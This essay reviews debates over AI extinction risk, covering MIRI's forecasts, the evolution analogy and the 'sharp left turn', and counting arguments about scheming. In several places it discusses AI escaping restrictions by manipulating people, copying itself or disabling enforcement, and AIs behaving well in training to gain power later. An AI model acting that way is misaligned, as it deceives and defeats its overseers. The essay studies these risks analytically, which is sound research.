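A theory can be true even if nobody can test it. One LessWrong user gave the example of people who have spent their lives in an underground bunker. They would conclude that things simply fall down. Newton's theory that all objects attract one another would seem stranger and more complicated to them, and they could not realistically test it, but it would still be better than theirs.

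Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme, will result in the extinction of humanity", without taking a side on whether it is true. We can't safely test the hypothesis directly unless we are already confident that it is false. Indirect experiments tend to require powerful AI, which would add to any danger. That leaves theory, so they ask what a mathematical model would need to contain.

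They explain their method with the example of a rocket. Alice has pointed it straight at the Moon. Bob says it will miss because the Moon will move before the rocket gets there. A model that can test Bob's argument need not be accurate in every way, but it has to let the Moon move. If the Moon stands still in the model, the rocket will hit it whether or not Bob is right.

They then go through an argument for extinction in the same way. People can't specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" are hard to define in physical terms. A model in which the AI has one button labelled "help" and another labelled "harm" therefore leaves out this difficulty. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to take things apart for resources, so the model must let it dismantle almost everything. Humans depend on their surroundings to survive, so the model needs some outcome that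 represents extinction. Finally, a powerful enough AI can get round restrictions, for instance by manipulating people, copying itself or disabling the mechanism that enforces them, so the model must allow at least one such escape.

Researchers would also need to solve the model, which means finding a strategy for the AI that they can prove is nearly the best for a given goal. They can do this for toy problems and some kinds of poker. The real world meets all the other conditions, but nobody can solve it. Each condition makes a model more complicated, so a model that meets them all may be too complicated to solve. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the danger might be "invisible" to current scientific methods, whether or not it is real.

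They present this as a possibility and have not proved that no manageable model exists. Their hypothesis also concerns unlimited optimisation, which may never be achievable, so it could be true even if no AI ever kills us. They allow that researchers might divide the problem into parts and study each with a simpler model. Similarly, physicists could teach the people in the bunker a lot about gravity by hanging heavy lead balls close together and measuring the tiny pull between them.

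The paper gives MIRI a respectable reason for having no decisive test, but it doesn't support a figure of 90 per cent. If scientific methods can't detect the danger, they also can't show that it is nearly certain, so anyone who claims to know must have learned it some other way.

### What the charge establishes

The lack of early predictions does not show that MIRI's view is false. If MIRI's theory and a more hopeful one predict the same things until near the end, their agreement can't count against only one of them. Besides pointing to the lack of early predictions, Barnett argued that the record of technological progress makes doom unlikely to begin with. Another critic of MIRI appealed to the history of prophecy, in which people who took unsupported predictions of doom seriously would often have sold their possessions needlessly. A defender replied that AI is less like a supernatural event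 than like a fire in a room with a dog in it, where anyone can see the flames growing. These arguments are about what to compare AI with, and someone could accept either comparison without considering falsifiability.

The charge does limit how confident anyone should be. Moving from Christiano's 20 per cent to MIRI's 90 takes strong evidence. If the two views agree about everything observed so far, that evidence can't come from watching AI develop and has to come entirely from the arguments. One commenter wrote that a claim deserves suspicion when it is untestable in practice and made with high confidence. The same limit applies to Barnett, whose figure of less than 20 per cent also depends on what he believed before the evidence came in. He would have to defend that starting point against someone who began at 50.

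The charge is most useful to people deciding whom to trust. Kokotajlo thought falsifiability was best suited to judging people. Fortune-tellers and pundits avoid saying anything that could set them apart from their audience, while good forecasters look for disagreements and bet on them. He rated MIRI above the average intellectual on this measure but below some others who worry about AI, and thought both he and Barnett had more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky. Readers who can follow MIRI's arguments may judge them directly, but those who can't have little reason to adopt Yudkowsky's 90 per cent estimate on trust, since he has not given outsiders the kind of record that would let them check his judgment.

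This leaves open whether to stop building AI. One commenter argued that only people who put the risk at something like 90 per cent need a strong case for it, and that a 5 per cent chance of AI killing everyone, or simply not knowing the chance, would be reason enough to stop. The former MIRI researcher asked Barnett why a risk of just under 20 per cent did not persuade him. Barnett answered that AI would probably bring large benefits to people alive today, including much lower mortality. He also said that a pause would barely reduce the danger, because he expected the main problems to arise long after people had gradually handed control to AIs.

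## Whether human evolution is evidence about trained AI

Watching AI develop may not separate MIRI's forecast from its rivals until late, so a finished example of a similar process would be valuable evidence. MIRI thinks human evolution is such an example. Over millions of years, natural selection favoured small changes that helped animals reproduce, and it eventually produced human intelligence. Gradient descent also makes a vast number of small changes to an AI, in the direction of a better score. MIRI's leaders use this comparison, the evolution analogy, to support claims about how suddenly an AI's abilities will grow and what goals it will have.

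### Sudden abilities and unintended goals

Soares makes both claims in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). On abilities, he calls human evolution "the one real example of intelligence being developed we have to look at". Animals improved slowly at flying high or carrying loads for hundreds of millions of years, and then humans with machines far surpassed them. People landed on the Moon without first being bred for rocket engineering over many generations. Soares expects that some AI will similarly become good at physics, bioengineering and psychology without much specific training in its most dangerous skills. He calls this moment a "sharp left turn".

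The claim about goals starts from inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well an individual's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Selection favoured genes that did well by this measure, yet people use contraception and few of them care how many copies of their genes exist. Yudkowsky concludes in *AGI Ruin* that training an AI very hard on an exact loss function doesn't produce an AI that goes on pursuing that function. He adds that this is what happened in human evolution, "the only case we know about".

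Soares combines the two claims. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they could not have reasoned about genetic fitness. When their descendants became able to, they did not start eating for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms. Soares imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains an AI in video games to accept being switched off and to answer moral questions well. Its staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then the AI's abilities increase sharply, and the restraint they trained into it fails.

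He also gives a reason beyond the analogy to expect this. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so they all push an AI towards general ability. He sees no comparably strong push towards the goals its developers prefer. He summarizes this as "capabilities generalize further than alignment".

Either claim could be true without the other, because an AI might improve smoothly and still end up with bad goals, or improve abruptly and keep good ones.

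Soares lists critics' usual replies about the human case, including that humans pulled ahead only because they invented culture, and that nothing growing up inside an existing culture could pull ahead in the same way. He does not answer them, writing that he will not argue further and that one sure way to avoid tackling the hard problem is not to believe in it. The next year, Pope developed the reply about culture into a full essay.

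### Pope's account of the human jump

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that a peculiarity of evolution explains why human abilities grew so quickly. An animal learns throughout its life, but its genes don't record what it has learned, so most of its knowledge is lost when it dies and its offspring have to start again. Selection then slightly changes which genes are common, and the cycle repeats. Humans partly avoided this loss when they began to pass on some of their knowledge through culture.

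Pope estimates how much this could have mattered. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while selection takes a single step. If only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters its culture, culture would still accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Even at one part in 100 million, it would be about 12 times faster. The estimate counts one adjustment in a brain as equal to one step of selection, which Pope thinks overstates what a step of selection contributes.

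On Pope's account, human brains had been getting better steadily. The improvement made little difference until people could build on what their parents had learned, and then it made an enormous difference very quickly. Pope thinks this fully explains the rapid change, so he sees no reason to believe that minds in general tend to become suddenly more capable.

He then looks for the same loss in AI training and doesn't find it. Developers spend most of their computing power on training one large network, and what it learns stays in its weights. They don't delete the network after a billion steps and then make one tiny change to the design of the next. Researchers have tried putting one learning process inside another. One such method used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner process than in the outer one, compared with about a billion times more for evolution. Later work got about the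 same performance after removing almost all of the inner computation.

Developers usually train each new model from scratch, which looks a little like a generation dying. Pope answers that each leading model uses far more computation than the one before, so reusing earlier training would gain little. If every model used ten times as much computation as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used a ninth as much as the newest, so reusing their training perfectly would add only about 11 per cent.

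Pope compares citing evolution to drawing lessons from a car company whose cars sometimes explode because the space clowns who run it fit landmines in place of hubcaps. Other car makers can learn almost nothing from this, because they were never going to use landmines. He says that to repeat the human jump, an AI developer would have to create an inner learner whose training ignores human values, give it about a billion times the resources of the outer process, and leave it entirely unsupervised.

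He describes two ways a fast takeoff could still happen. AIs could do AI research, and progress would speed up sharply around the time they contribute more than humans do. Or they could gather their own training data, for instance by running a rapid cycle of biology experiments. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human jump and to leave time for experiments along the way.

Pope also expects alignment methods to keep working as abilities grow. He lists eight methods, including training on human ratings, and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicts no catastrophic interference between any method and any advance. He urges researchers to test these pairs but reports no tests himself. He makes an exception for methods that depend on a network's internal structure. He is more worried about AIs that refine their own training data, because the feedback could carry them away from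 human values.

### Whether culture explains it

Pope's essay won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest, which prompted two long replies. One was by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. Pope had argued that if we understand what caused the jump in human capabilities, and that cause is absent from AI development, we should stop mentioning evolution in forecasts. Mowshowitz objected that this standard of evidence would rule out almost every argument from history, since some detail of the cause always differs.

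Mowshowitz also asked what we would think if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and people consciously devoted themselves to spreading their genes. He argued that we would surely be less worried about AI, so what actually happened must be a reason to worry more. This correctly applies the rule from *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, but it doesn't show that the evidence is strong.

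The strength of human evolution as evidence depends on how likely the human jump was without any general tendency for minds to leap. Suppose someone begins with even odds that such a tendency exists, and is sure that it would have produced the jump. If culture would have produced the jump anyway, as Pope thinks, they should stay at 50 per cent. If culture alone had only an even chance of producing it, they should move to 67 per cent, and if it had one chance in ten, to 91 per cent. Pope's claim of "no evidence" therefore requires near-certainty that culture alone would have produced the jump.

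Jan Kulveit, in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, challenges that certainty. Many animals pass things on without genes. Parents teach, offspring imitate, mothers' hormones affect their young, and beavers inherit dams. About a tenth of the neurons in some regions of a monkey's cortex fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which Kulveit interprets as a mechanism for learning by imitation. If passing on more knowledge was so valuable and animals already had the means, he finds it suspicious that no species before humans had gained the benefit.

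Kulveit suggests that culture may have been a second evolutionary process. Ideas and practices spread from brain to brain, and the useful ones survived and changed. This process ran much faster than genetic evolution and led to the use of fire, language and trade. In that case, the crucial step might have been small and sudden. He imagines a world in which any ancestor who repeats a particular 128-bit string casts a spell that makes them 50 per cent fitter. Our ancestors' brains could have had ample capacity to pass on knowledge for a long time, but nothing would have happened until one of them stumbled on the string.

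Kulveit does not claim to know that this is what happened. He shares Pope's doubts about people who draw strong conclusions from human evolution, including conclusions about sudden jumps. But he argues that nobody understands the event well enough to declare it irrelevant.

The dates also count against Pope's argument. One commenter on his essay counted at least two jumps, the appearance of behaviourally modern humans and the much later rise of farming societies. Removing a single bottleneck explains at most one of them, unless culture itself has thresholds. Another commenter, under Kulveit's reply, noted that *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old but began farming only about 12,000 years ago. For most of that time, humans were only moderately more capable than their relatives. This doesn't help MIRI much either, because a takeoff so long after the species appeared does not look like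 the direct result of crossing a threshold of intelligence.

In reply to Kulveit, Pope mostly copied over their earlier exchanges and said he did not want to spend more time arguing about the essay. Kulveit thought Pope had moved towards a more general claim, that progress is sudden when there is a large unused resource to exploit. That claim is easier to defend, but we can conclude much less about AI from it unless someone can show that AI has no such resource.

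Kulveit thinks AI training may have a similar bottleneck. He suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, then asking about it in a fresh chat. GPT-4 won't have retained the explanation, whereas a person would. Much of what such a model works out in a conversation is lost when the conversation ends, which resembles the loss that Pope attributes to death. An AI that kept what it learned on the job and shared it with thousands of copies would remove a real bottleneck. Kulveit doesn't estimate the gain, and it could be far smaller than a billionfold, but Pope's claim that AI training has no comparable gain available is too strong.

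Mowshowitz thought Pope had conceded most of what mattered anyway. An AI that does AI research resembles humans working out how to teach other humans, and one that collects its own training data resembles humans building a culture. If either could produce vastly superhuman AI within a few years, Mowshowitz would call that a sharp enough left turn. Pope could reply that the cause still matters, because developers can study AI-run research as it develops. Mowshowitz doubted that experiments on weak systems would show how strong ones behave. Christiano and Yudkowsky have the same disagreement about the first critical try.

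### How much of a brain a genome can specify

The claim about goals raises the separate question of how closely selection ever controlled what people want. Yudkowsky gave figures for this in a chatroom conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander, which MIRI published as *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*. The human genome has about 3 billion positions, each holding one of four chemical letters. Each letter takes two bits to record, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Yudkowsky assumes that 90 per cent of this is junk and that a tenth of the remainder concerns the brain's wiring, which leaves 7.5 megabytes to wire a brain with about 100 trillion connections.

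Those 7.5 megabytes are 60 million bits, or one bit for every 1.7 million connections. Even the entire genome would supply only one bit for about every 17,000 connections, so genes can't specify a person's values connection by connection. They can set up general rules for growth and learning, along with some circuits that make sugar pleasant and injury painful. The brain learns the rest from experience.

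Gradient descent has no such bottleneck. In a network with 100 billion weights, each step computes a separate adjustment for every weight. The feedback is also much richer, because training can score a network on each word it produces, while selection acts on how many offspring an animal leaves over its whole life.

Pope had used this difference in an earlier essay to explain why people don't want genetic fitness. Our distant ancestors had no concept of it, so none of them could care about it more than others did, and selection can only act on traits that vary. Turner, whom Pope quotes, gives the same explanation in terms of learning. If reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, a person who never thinks about genetic fitness cannot learn to value it. Selection could attach feelings to food, pain and children, which ancestral humans did encounter and think about.

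Unlike ancestral humans, who had no concept of genetic fitness, a language model has been trained on text about the things its developers care about. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the 2025 book, points out that Claude can give an excellent definition of genetic fitness on request. It grants that a model can understand its developers' intentions without adopting them, but training can still act on the model's concept of what they want.

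The critics' best argument against using humans to estimate how badly training will go is that selection worked through a narrow channel, with crude feedback and no foresight, and that its subjects couldn't conceive of what it was selecting for. Soares himself accepts that people have a better chance than selection did, because they can foresee problems and adjust their training. He says a fuller case for pessimism would have to acknowledge this and explain why current proposals still aren't hopeful.

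But networks with different goals can get the same score in training, so adjusting every weight is not the same as choosing a goal.

Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from his figure of 7.5 megabytes. Alexander had asked why an AI punished for stealing would learn "don't get caught" when most children come to feel that stealing is wrong. Yudkowsky compared children to animals that grow thicker fur in cold weather. The cold doesn't contain instructions for making fur. These animals inherit extra machinery for responding to cold in this way, and a species without it might freeze. Children likewise inherit parts that a decent upbringing can build into a conscience. He thinks gradient descent on a huge network would not recreate those parts, which came from a particular history of trading favours, cheating and detecting cheats.

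So the same figures support two compatible conclusions. Selection's lack of control helps explain why humans don't pursue genetic fitness, and its peculiar products help explain why humans are often kind. The critics can't assume that AI will turn out friendly because children do, and Yudkowsky can't assume that training has no other way to produce a conscience because AI lacks the human machinery. When Alexander asked why engineers couldn't copy the relevant design, Yudkowsky said he thought he understood how it worked in humans but that this did not solve his problem.

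Some critics also deny that selection failed. One commenter argued that humans have succeeded at copying their genes, since there are about 8 billion of us and at most 300,000 chimpanzees. Others answered that insects do better, that birth rates in rich countries have fallen below replacement, and that a species which destroyed itself would not count as a success. In any case, the population figures don't measure what people want. A person can have six children without ever wanting to spread their genes, and MIRI's worry is about what a mind does when its goals differ from what it was selected for.

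*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* makes a subtler objection. It argues that selection favours particular traits in particular surroundings, such as a liking for ripe fruit, and that fitness measures how strongly it favours them. When the surroundings change, so do the favoured traits. Developers training a network to classify pictures would select for the same thing throughout, so the network should be much more likely to do it. One reader accepted most of the biology but still thought natural selection a reasonable analogy for an AI that ends up with the wrong goals. That seems right, within limits. The objection weakens the claim that humans missed a clear target, but people's tastes did form in one environment and then have different results in another.

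### Breeding

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano develops his comparison with animal breeding by imagining people breeding humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction. He thinks the resulting humans would quite likely have both traits across the current range of human ability. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only "at a level very far beyond current human abilities".

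That is a forecast about an experiment nobody has run, and Christiano calls the conclusion tentative. Dogs are the nearest real case, and selecting them for friendliness did produce friendliness. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* reports that, compared with wolves, dogs have lower levels of stress hormones and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and that many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked.

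The same essay admits that a superintelligent dog might still be a disaster. Dogs love their owners, but a dog with unlimited power might replace us with owners who never go to work and always want to play. Breeding could give an animal real affection for people without making it want what people want. The essay answers that breeders would have time to correct this as they raised the dogs' intelligence, so the argument again depends on whether intelligence would rise gradually enough.

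Yudkowsky and Soares restated the evolution analogy in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of their 2025 book. In a discussion of the book, a critic asked how MIRI answered the breeding comparison, since he could find no answer in the chapter's online supplement. Yudkowsky had praised Christiano's post as a whole when it appeared, but the critic knew of no reply on this point. A MIRI staff member then offered a reply, stressing that it was his own. As far as he remembered, neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had seen it, and he imagined they would be lukewarm about it.

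The reply compared AI developers to the deer that tigers hunt. Tigers look bright orange to us, but deer can't easily tell orange from green, so the tigers are well hidden from them. Selection worked on what the deer could see and left the rest free to vary. On this view, developers can likewise select an AI for good behaviour on the features they test while it becomes strange in ways they aren't measuring. Dog breeders have the advantage of starting with an animal whose nature they roughly know, yet those who bred pugs for flat faces got dogs that struggle to breathe.

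The tiger illustrates an unmeasured trait well, but it doesn't show that an AI's unmeasured traits will be dangerous. Many of the traits that dog breeders left to chance are harmless. To get from "strange" to "deadly", the staff member also had to claim that very different minds would pass the same tests and that most of them would not be what the developers had in mind. The critic disputed that claim with evidence about how neural networks learn. Neither side's case depended on the animal examples by then, because they were arguing about what training produces.

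MIRI's lack of an official answer is odd. Christiano is one of the institute's best-informed critics, and his comparison, which challenges the book's central analogy, was three years old when the book came out. The missing answer supports the complaint about missing arguments better than most of the examples from 2021, because MIRI could have addressed the comparison in a few pages.

### Learning within a human life

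Pope and Turner think AI training should be compared with how one person learns. In his earlier essay, Pope argued that a brain, like a network in training, adjusts a huge number of connections directly in response to experience. There are also billions of people to learn from, with different upbringings and temperaments, while our species evolved only once. Researchers can observe children learning today, which they can't do with early human evolution. Pope gave roughly 60 per cent of the weight to human learning, 4 per cent to evolution and the rest to other sources, though he later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning itself.

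The way people form values is a more encouraging comparison than evolution, because people mostly come to value things they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs would not want a future without them, and Pope doubts that giving such a person great power would change this. He therefore challenges the idea that greater ability by itself makes values alien.

Pope concedes that people do not just pursue whatever trained them. Most people would refuse to press a button that stimulated their brain's reward circuits as strongly as possible but killed someone they love. This is reassuring about human character, but it also means that a mind can fail to want its own training signal. Pope's preferred evidence therefore supports a mild version of the claim about goals. Whether that is good or bad news for AI depends on what the mind wants instead.

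A commenter asked about a snake with human-level intelligence, raised in a human family and sent to chemistry lessons. Pope agreed that it would probably learn very different values from its classmates, because its reward circuits would be different. This is close to Yudkowsky's point about fur. Upbringing acts on a brain that evolution shaped, so studying upbringing doesn't make evolution irrelevant. Unlike parents, who can't choose what a child's brain rewards, developers can choose what to reward. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* considers this an advantage, since our brains sometimes reward us for cruelty and cheating. But it overstates developers' control by calling it complete. They often train with a reward that another network has learned from human ratings, and nobody knows exactly what that network rewards.

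Pope's reply to Yudkowsky's podcast interview, *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, discusses why people like ice cream. Sugar and fat marked good food in the ancestral world, and selection left us with circuits that reward eating them. When a person tries ice cream, these circuits fire, and the person seeks out more. Pope does not see this as a mysterious failure. His practical lesson is not to reward AIs for bad actions, though he admits that this can be hard.

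Commenters thought this made the problem sound smaller than it is. In the ancestral world, "eat nourishing food" and "eat sweet, fatty food" led to nearly the same meals. No example from that world could have taught an animal one rule and ruled out the other, because ice cream did not exist. Likewise, a developer may reward exactly the right actions and still teach an AI a rule that gives terrible results in a situation nobody has met. Pope can answer that developers, unlike natural selection, can add new examples when they notice such a case, but this works only for cases they notice in time.

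The ice cream objection seems to me the most valuable part of the evolution analogy, though it doesn't depend on evolution and applies to anything that learns from a limited set of examples, including a child or a spam filter.

### Evidence or only an example

*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (Soares, October 2022) distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that humans do not literally optimise for genetic fitness and regularly trade it off against other things they value. Soares hopes this is uncontroversial, and it should be. The second is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only the way ours include genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He accepts that this is more open to argument.

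The uncontroversial claim about goals is enough to refute anyone who says that a mind must want whatever its training selected for. That takes only one counterexample, regardless of how crude selection was or how small genomes are, so none of Pope's objections affect this use of the claim. But one example shows only that such a failure is possible, not how often it happens or whether it will happen in the next case.

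In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, MIRI's Soares says he expects minds grown by training to care about "correlates of the training signal in weird and specific ways", and compares them to humans. The comparison makes this outcome probable for AI only if the human case is typical. The information bottleneck, the missing concept and evolution's lack of foresight are reasons to think it was unusually bad. They don't show that AI training will go well, but they do mean that someone who began with no view about training should become only slightly more pessimistic after learning that humans use contraception.

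The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, defends the comparison by arguing that evolution is our only example of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence inside it. He accepts that gradient descent is different but doesn't think the differences matter to the lessons he draws. Being the only example makes evolution worth studying but not necessarily representative, and whether the differences matter is what is in dispute.

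In 2008 Yudkowsky mocked people who expected neural networks to become intelligent because they resembled brains, writing that no law makes two things that are alike in one property alike in another. Pope's demand for a shared mechanism applies the same principle to MIRI's analogy. A critic of Soares asked whether the analogy had ever helped anyone predict anything about training other than doom. The critic couldn't see how it helped predict which training methods work better or what kinds of pattern networks tend to learn. An analogy that had already led to some correct predictions of that kind would deserve more trust when applied to superintelligence.

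The lack of such successes matters more because Soares expects little new evidence. In a note to *A central AI alignment problem*, he imagines a reader asking whether his view is unfalsifiable. He replies that he is naming in advance some things he won't count as evidence against it, such as language models that answer moral questions well. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might seeing AI reach certain milestones of ability without a sharp left turn, though he can't yet say which ones. He admits that most of the early warning he expected has already arrived. If so, his argument depends heavily on how much human evolution can prove about trained AI.

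The claim about abilities is less well supported than the claim about goals. Human evolution is contested even as an example, because critics can accept that human power grew explosively while denying that individual minds changed suddenly. Its strength as evidence depends on a piece of prehistory that Pope explains too confidently and MIRI hardly explains at all. The analogy is also less necessary now, since Pope accepts that AI research by AIs could bring a fast takeoff. It would still have to give a reason to expect alignment to fail at the same moment, and Soares's argument about general ability supports that expectation better than the history of apes does.

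A January 2025 review of the debate, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, finds reasons for both reassurance and concern in an improved version of the analogy, but is mostly pessimistic. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy AIs will have and how closely people will supervise them. That fits the comparisons above. Developers are somewhat like breeders while they choose an AI's training data and check the results. If they let AIs decide what to learn from and pass the results on to their successors, the process starts to resemble human culture, which led people away from what selection had favoured without anyone supervising it. Pope considered self-chosen training data the riskier of his two routes.

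## Turner's objection that the explicit arguments misdescribe training

Comparisons with evolution and dog breeding substitute for a direct account of what training does to a network. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Alex Turner argues that the direct accounts pessimists have written are wrong because they rest on confused ideas about machine learning. Christiano, by contrast, wants pessimists to supply the missing steps in their arguments. Turner won't even call *AGI Ruin* overconfident, because that would imply that its questions are reasonable.

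Turner includes himself in the criticism, and now thinks he misdirected the thousands of hours he spent proving theorems about AIs that seek power. He objects to the idea that a language model with only light training on human ratings will turn against its makers, even though nobody trained it to pursue goals. He does not argue that alignment is easy, and he still worries about states misusing AI and about people setting AI agents to work on large projects.

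A commenter asked about a different case, in which developers train an AI by reinforcement learning for a very long time, until it pursues outcomes in all kinds of settings. Turner agreed that this might well be dangerous, though he did not think it obviously led to doom. He wrote, "You train for agency, you might well get agency." This exception matters more now than it did in 2024, because every frontier laboratory is scaling up reinforcement learning, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026).

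### What reward does

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning typically involves creating a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal. He inferred that a clever enough system would tend to seize control of the signal, a failure known as "wireheading". Turner calls this nonsense. He says that in the methods developers use, reward controls how strongly training changes the network's weights.

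Suppose a network chooses between a green button and a red one, and a single weight *w* sets how often it presses green. At *w* = 0 it presses each button half the time. The developers reward it for pressing green. After each press, a simple training rule changes the weight by

Δ*w* = α × *R* × ∂ log *p* / ∂*w*

where *R* is the reward, *p* is the probability the network gave to the button it pressed, and α sets the size of the step. The last term gives the direction that makes the same press more likely next time. With the usual formula for turning a weight into a probability, and α = 1, a reward of 1 for pressing green raises the chance of green from 50 to 62 per cent. A reward of 2 raises it to 73 per cent, and a reward of zero changes nothing. Modern methods replace *R* with a measure of how far the reward exceeded expectations, but it still scales the step.

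The network in this example never receives the reward as an input. It ends up pressing green, perhaps only out of habit. A much more sophisticated network might press green because it wanted reward and had worked out how to get it. The formula is the same in both cases, so the fact that developers trained an AI with reward doesn't by itself show that the AI wants reward.

Some programs do search for high reward as they run, such as the game-playing programs commenters mentioned, which look ahead through possible moves and pick the most promising. Turner accepted that such designs are possible, but said that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, still played extremely well with its look-ahead switched off. He also said that direct search for reward had not worked at scale.

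If Turner is right, Bostrom's argument for wireheading fails, and so does any other argument that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers by definition. Turner says that Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* made this mistake too. But *AGI Ruin* also claims that training an AI hard on a loss function does not produce an AI that wants to minimise it. That claim is close to Turner's own point, and MIRI's case depends on it far more than on wireheading. In the discussion under Turner's *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, one commenter thought that no one really expects an AI to care about literal reward, just as no one expects evolution to make people spend their days copying their DNA in test tubes. The commenter then recalled that Bostrom had relied on the idea.

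The argument that survival and resources help with almost any goal also withstands Turner's objection, because it does not depend on where the goal came from. Turner's point about reward rules out one possible goal for an AI, but not others.

### Counting schemers and counting functions

Turner's other main target is the counting argument that training will probably produce bad goals because most goals compatible with the training are bad. He takes his example from Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether an AI might perform well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith calls this "scheming" and puts its probability at 25 per cent if developers use baseline methods to train a goal-directed AI sophisticated enough to scheme.

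An AI that behaves well in training without scheming needs fairly specific goals, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well now would help it gain the power to pursue that goal later. There are therefore "more" possible schemers that score well, and other things equal, we should expect training to select one.

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything general. A network "overfits" when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. Far more functions overfit than generalise, so training should produce a network that overfits.

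A panel with four switches and a lamp illustrates the count. The switches have 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 settings. A rule determines whether the lamp is on or off at each setting, so there are 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 possible rules. Suppose the true rule is "the lamp is on when the first switch is up", and a learner sees the correct answer for eight settings. The lamp could be on or off at each of the other eight, so 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 rules fit what the learner has seen, and only one of them is right about all the rest. A learner that picked at random among the 256 would find the true rule about 0.4 per cent of the time.

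Belrose and Pope give a real case with much larger numbers. Researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of functions that fit those 992 has more than 430 million digits, and the share of them that get even half of the new problems right is too small for standard software to compute. Yet networks trained this way generalise to new problems. Larger networks can represent even more functions that fit the training problems but fail on new ones, but they usually generalise better than smaller networks.

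Training can also find the bad networks. One group deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. The resulting networks had near-perfect training scores but did no better than chance on new examples, and their weights were often close to those of networks that generalised well. Ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent on the new examples, so it clearly doesn't pick at random from all the networks that fit the training examples.

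Belrose and Pope trace the error to the "principle of indifference", the rule that one should treat all outcomes as equally likely when one has no reason to favour any. The rule's result depends on how one lists the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with a nineteenth-century puzzle, Bertrand's paradox, in which you draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle with its corners on the edge, then draw a random straight line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is one third if you choose its two ends at random, one half if you choose its distance from the centre along a radius, and one quarter if you choose its midpoint from anywhere in the circle. The question has no answer until someone says how the line is chosen. Similarly, the likelihood that an AI has particular goals depends on how training selects them.

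This shows that the simplest counting argument is unsound in form. Developers can catch an overfitted network by testing it on new examples, but a schemer would pass those tests, because it aims to look good and can tell what the developers want to see. The success of networks on new examples is therefore hardly evidence against scheming itself.

Belrose and Pope go further and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Showing that an argument is bad doesn't justify so low a figure. They also give positive reasons, but only very briefly. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. One commenter on Turner's memo agreed that scaling up networks with light training on human ratings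 probably would not produce a schemer, but put the chance at more like 5%.

### Weighting the count

Defenders of the counting argument mostly accept that counting functions is a mistake. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who introduced the modern idea of scheming, said he had always meant something else, such as counting settings of a network's weights. Many settings can compute the same function, and simple functions tend to have more settings than complicated ones. Counting settings therefore gives more weight to simple functions, which also explains why networks generalise.

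Suppose the eight examples on the switch panel rule out every short rule except the first-switch rule. Each remaining candidate is then the first-switch rule plus a list of exceptions. Naming one of 16 settings takes four bits, so let each exception make a rule 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 times less likely. The weights of all 256 rules add up to (1 + 1/16)<sup>8</sup>, or about 1.62 times the weight of the true rule. Weighting the same 256 rules this way reverses the conclusion, because it raises the true rule's chance from 0.4 per cent to 62 per cent.

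Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued that a proper weighting still favours bad goals. A design that means "pursue whatever goal happens to be in this slot" is short because it leaves the goal unspecified. An arbitrary goal then fills the slot, and most such goals have nothing to do with human welfare. If the AI is clever enough to scheme, any of these goals leads to good behaviour in training, so training doesn't select between them. Byrnes conceded that the argument gives negligible evidence of doom if there are other reasons to think this kind of scheming isn't a realistic possibility.

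Belrose and Pope had already rejected the idea of a slot. They think a network learns many habits that particular situations trigger, and that people describe the result as having a goal. A general planning engine that could serve any goal would be inefficient, since most of the information it held would be irrelevant to the current task. They also doubt that an explicit objective inside an AI would lead to scheming. They imagine hospital software that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one a second program scores as least likely to end in a lawsuit. Searching through more plans would produce odd ones, such as having the staff clean the operating theatre forever and never operate, but they don't expect it to produce a plan to blackmail the management.

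The example is good, but it assumes a narrow scoring program that has learned from past operations. Byrnes's argument concerns an AI that understands its own situation and plans far ahead, and developers do want AIs that can switch between very different tasks. Whether training such an AI produces anything like a slot is an empirical question that neither side can answer by counting.

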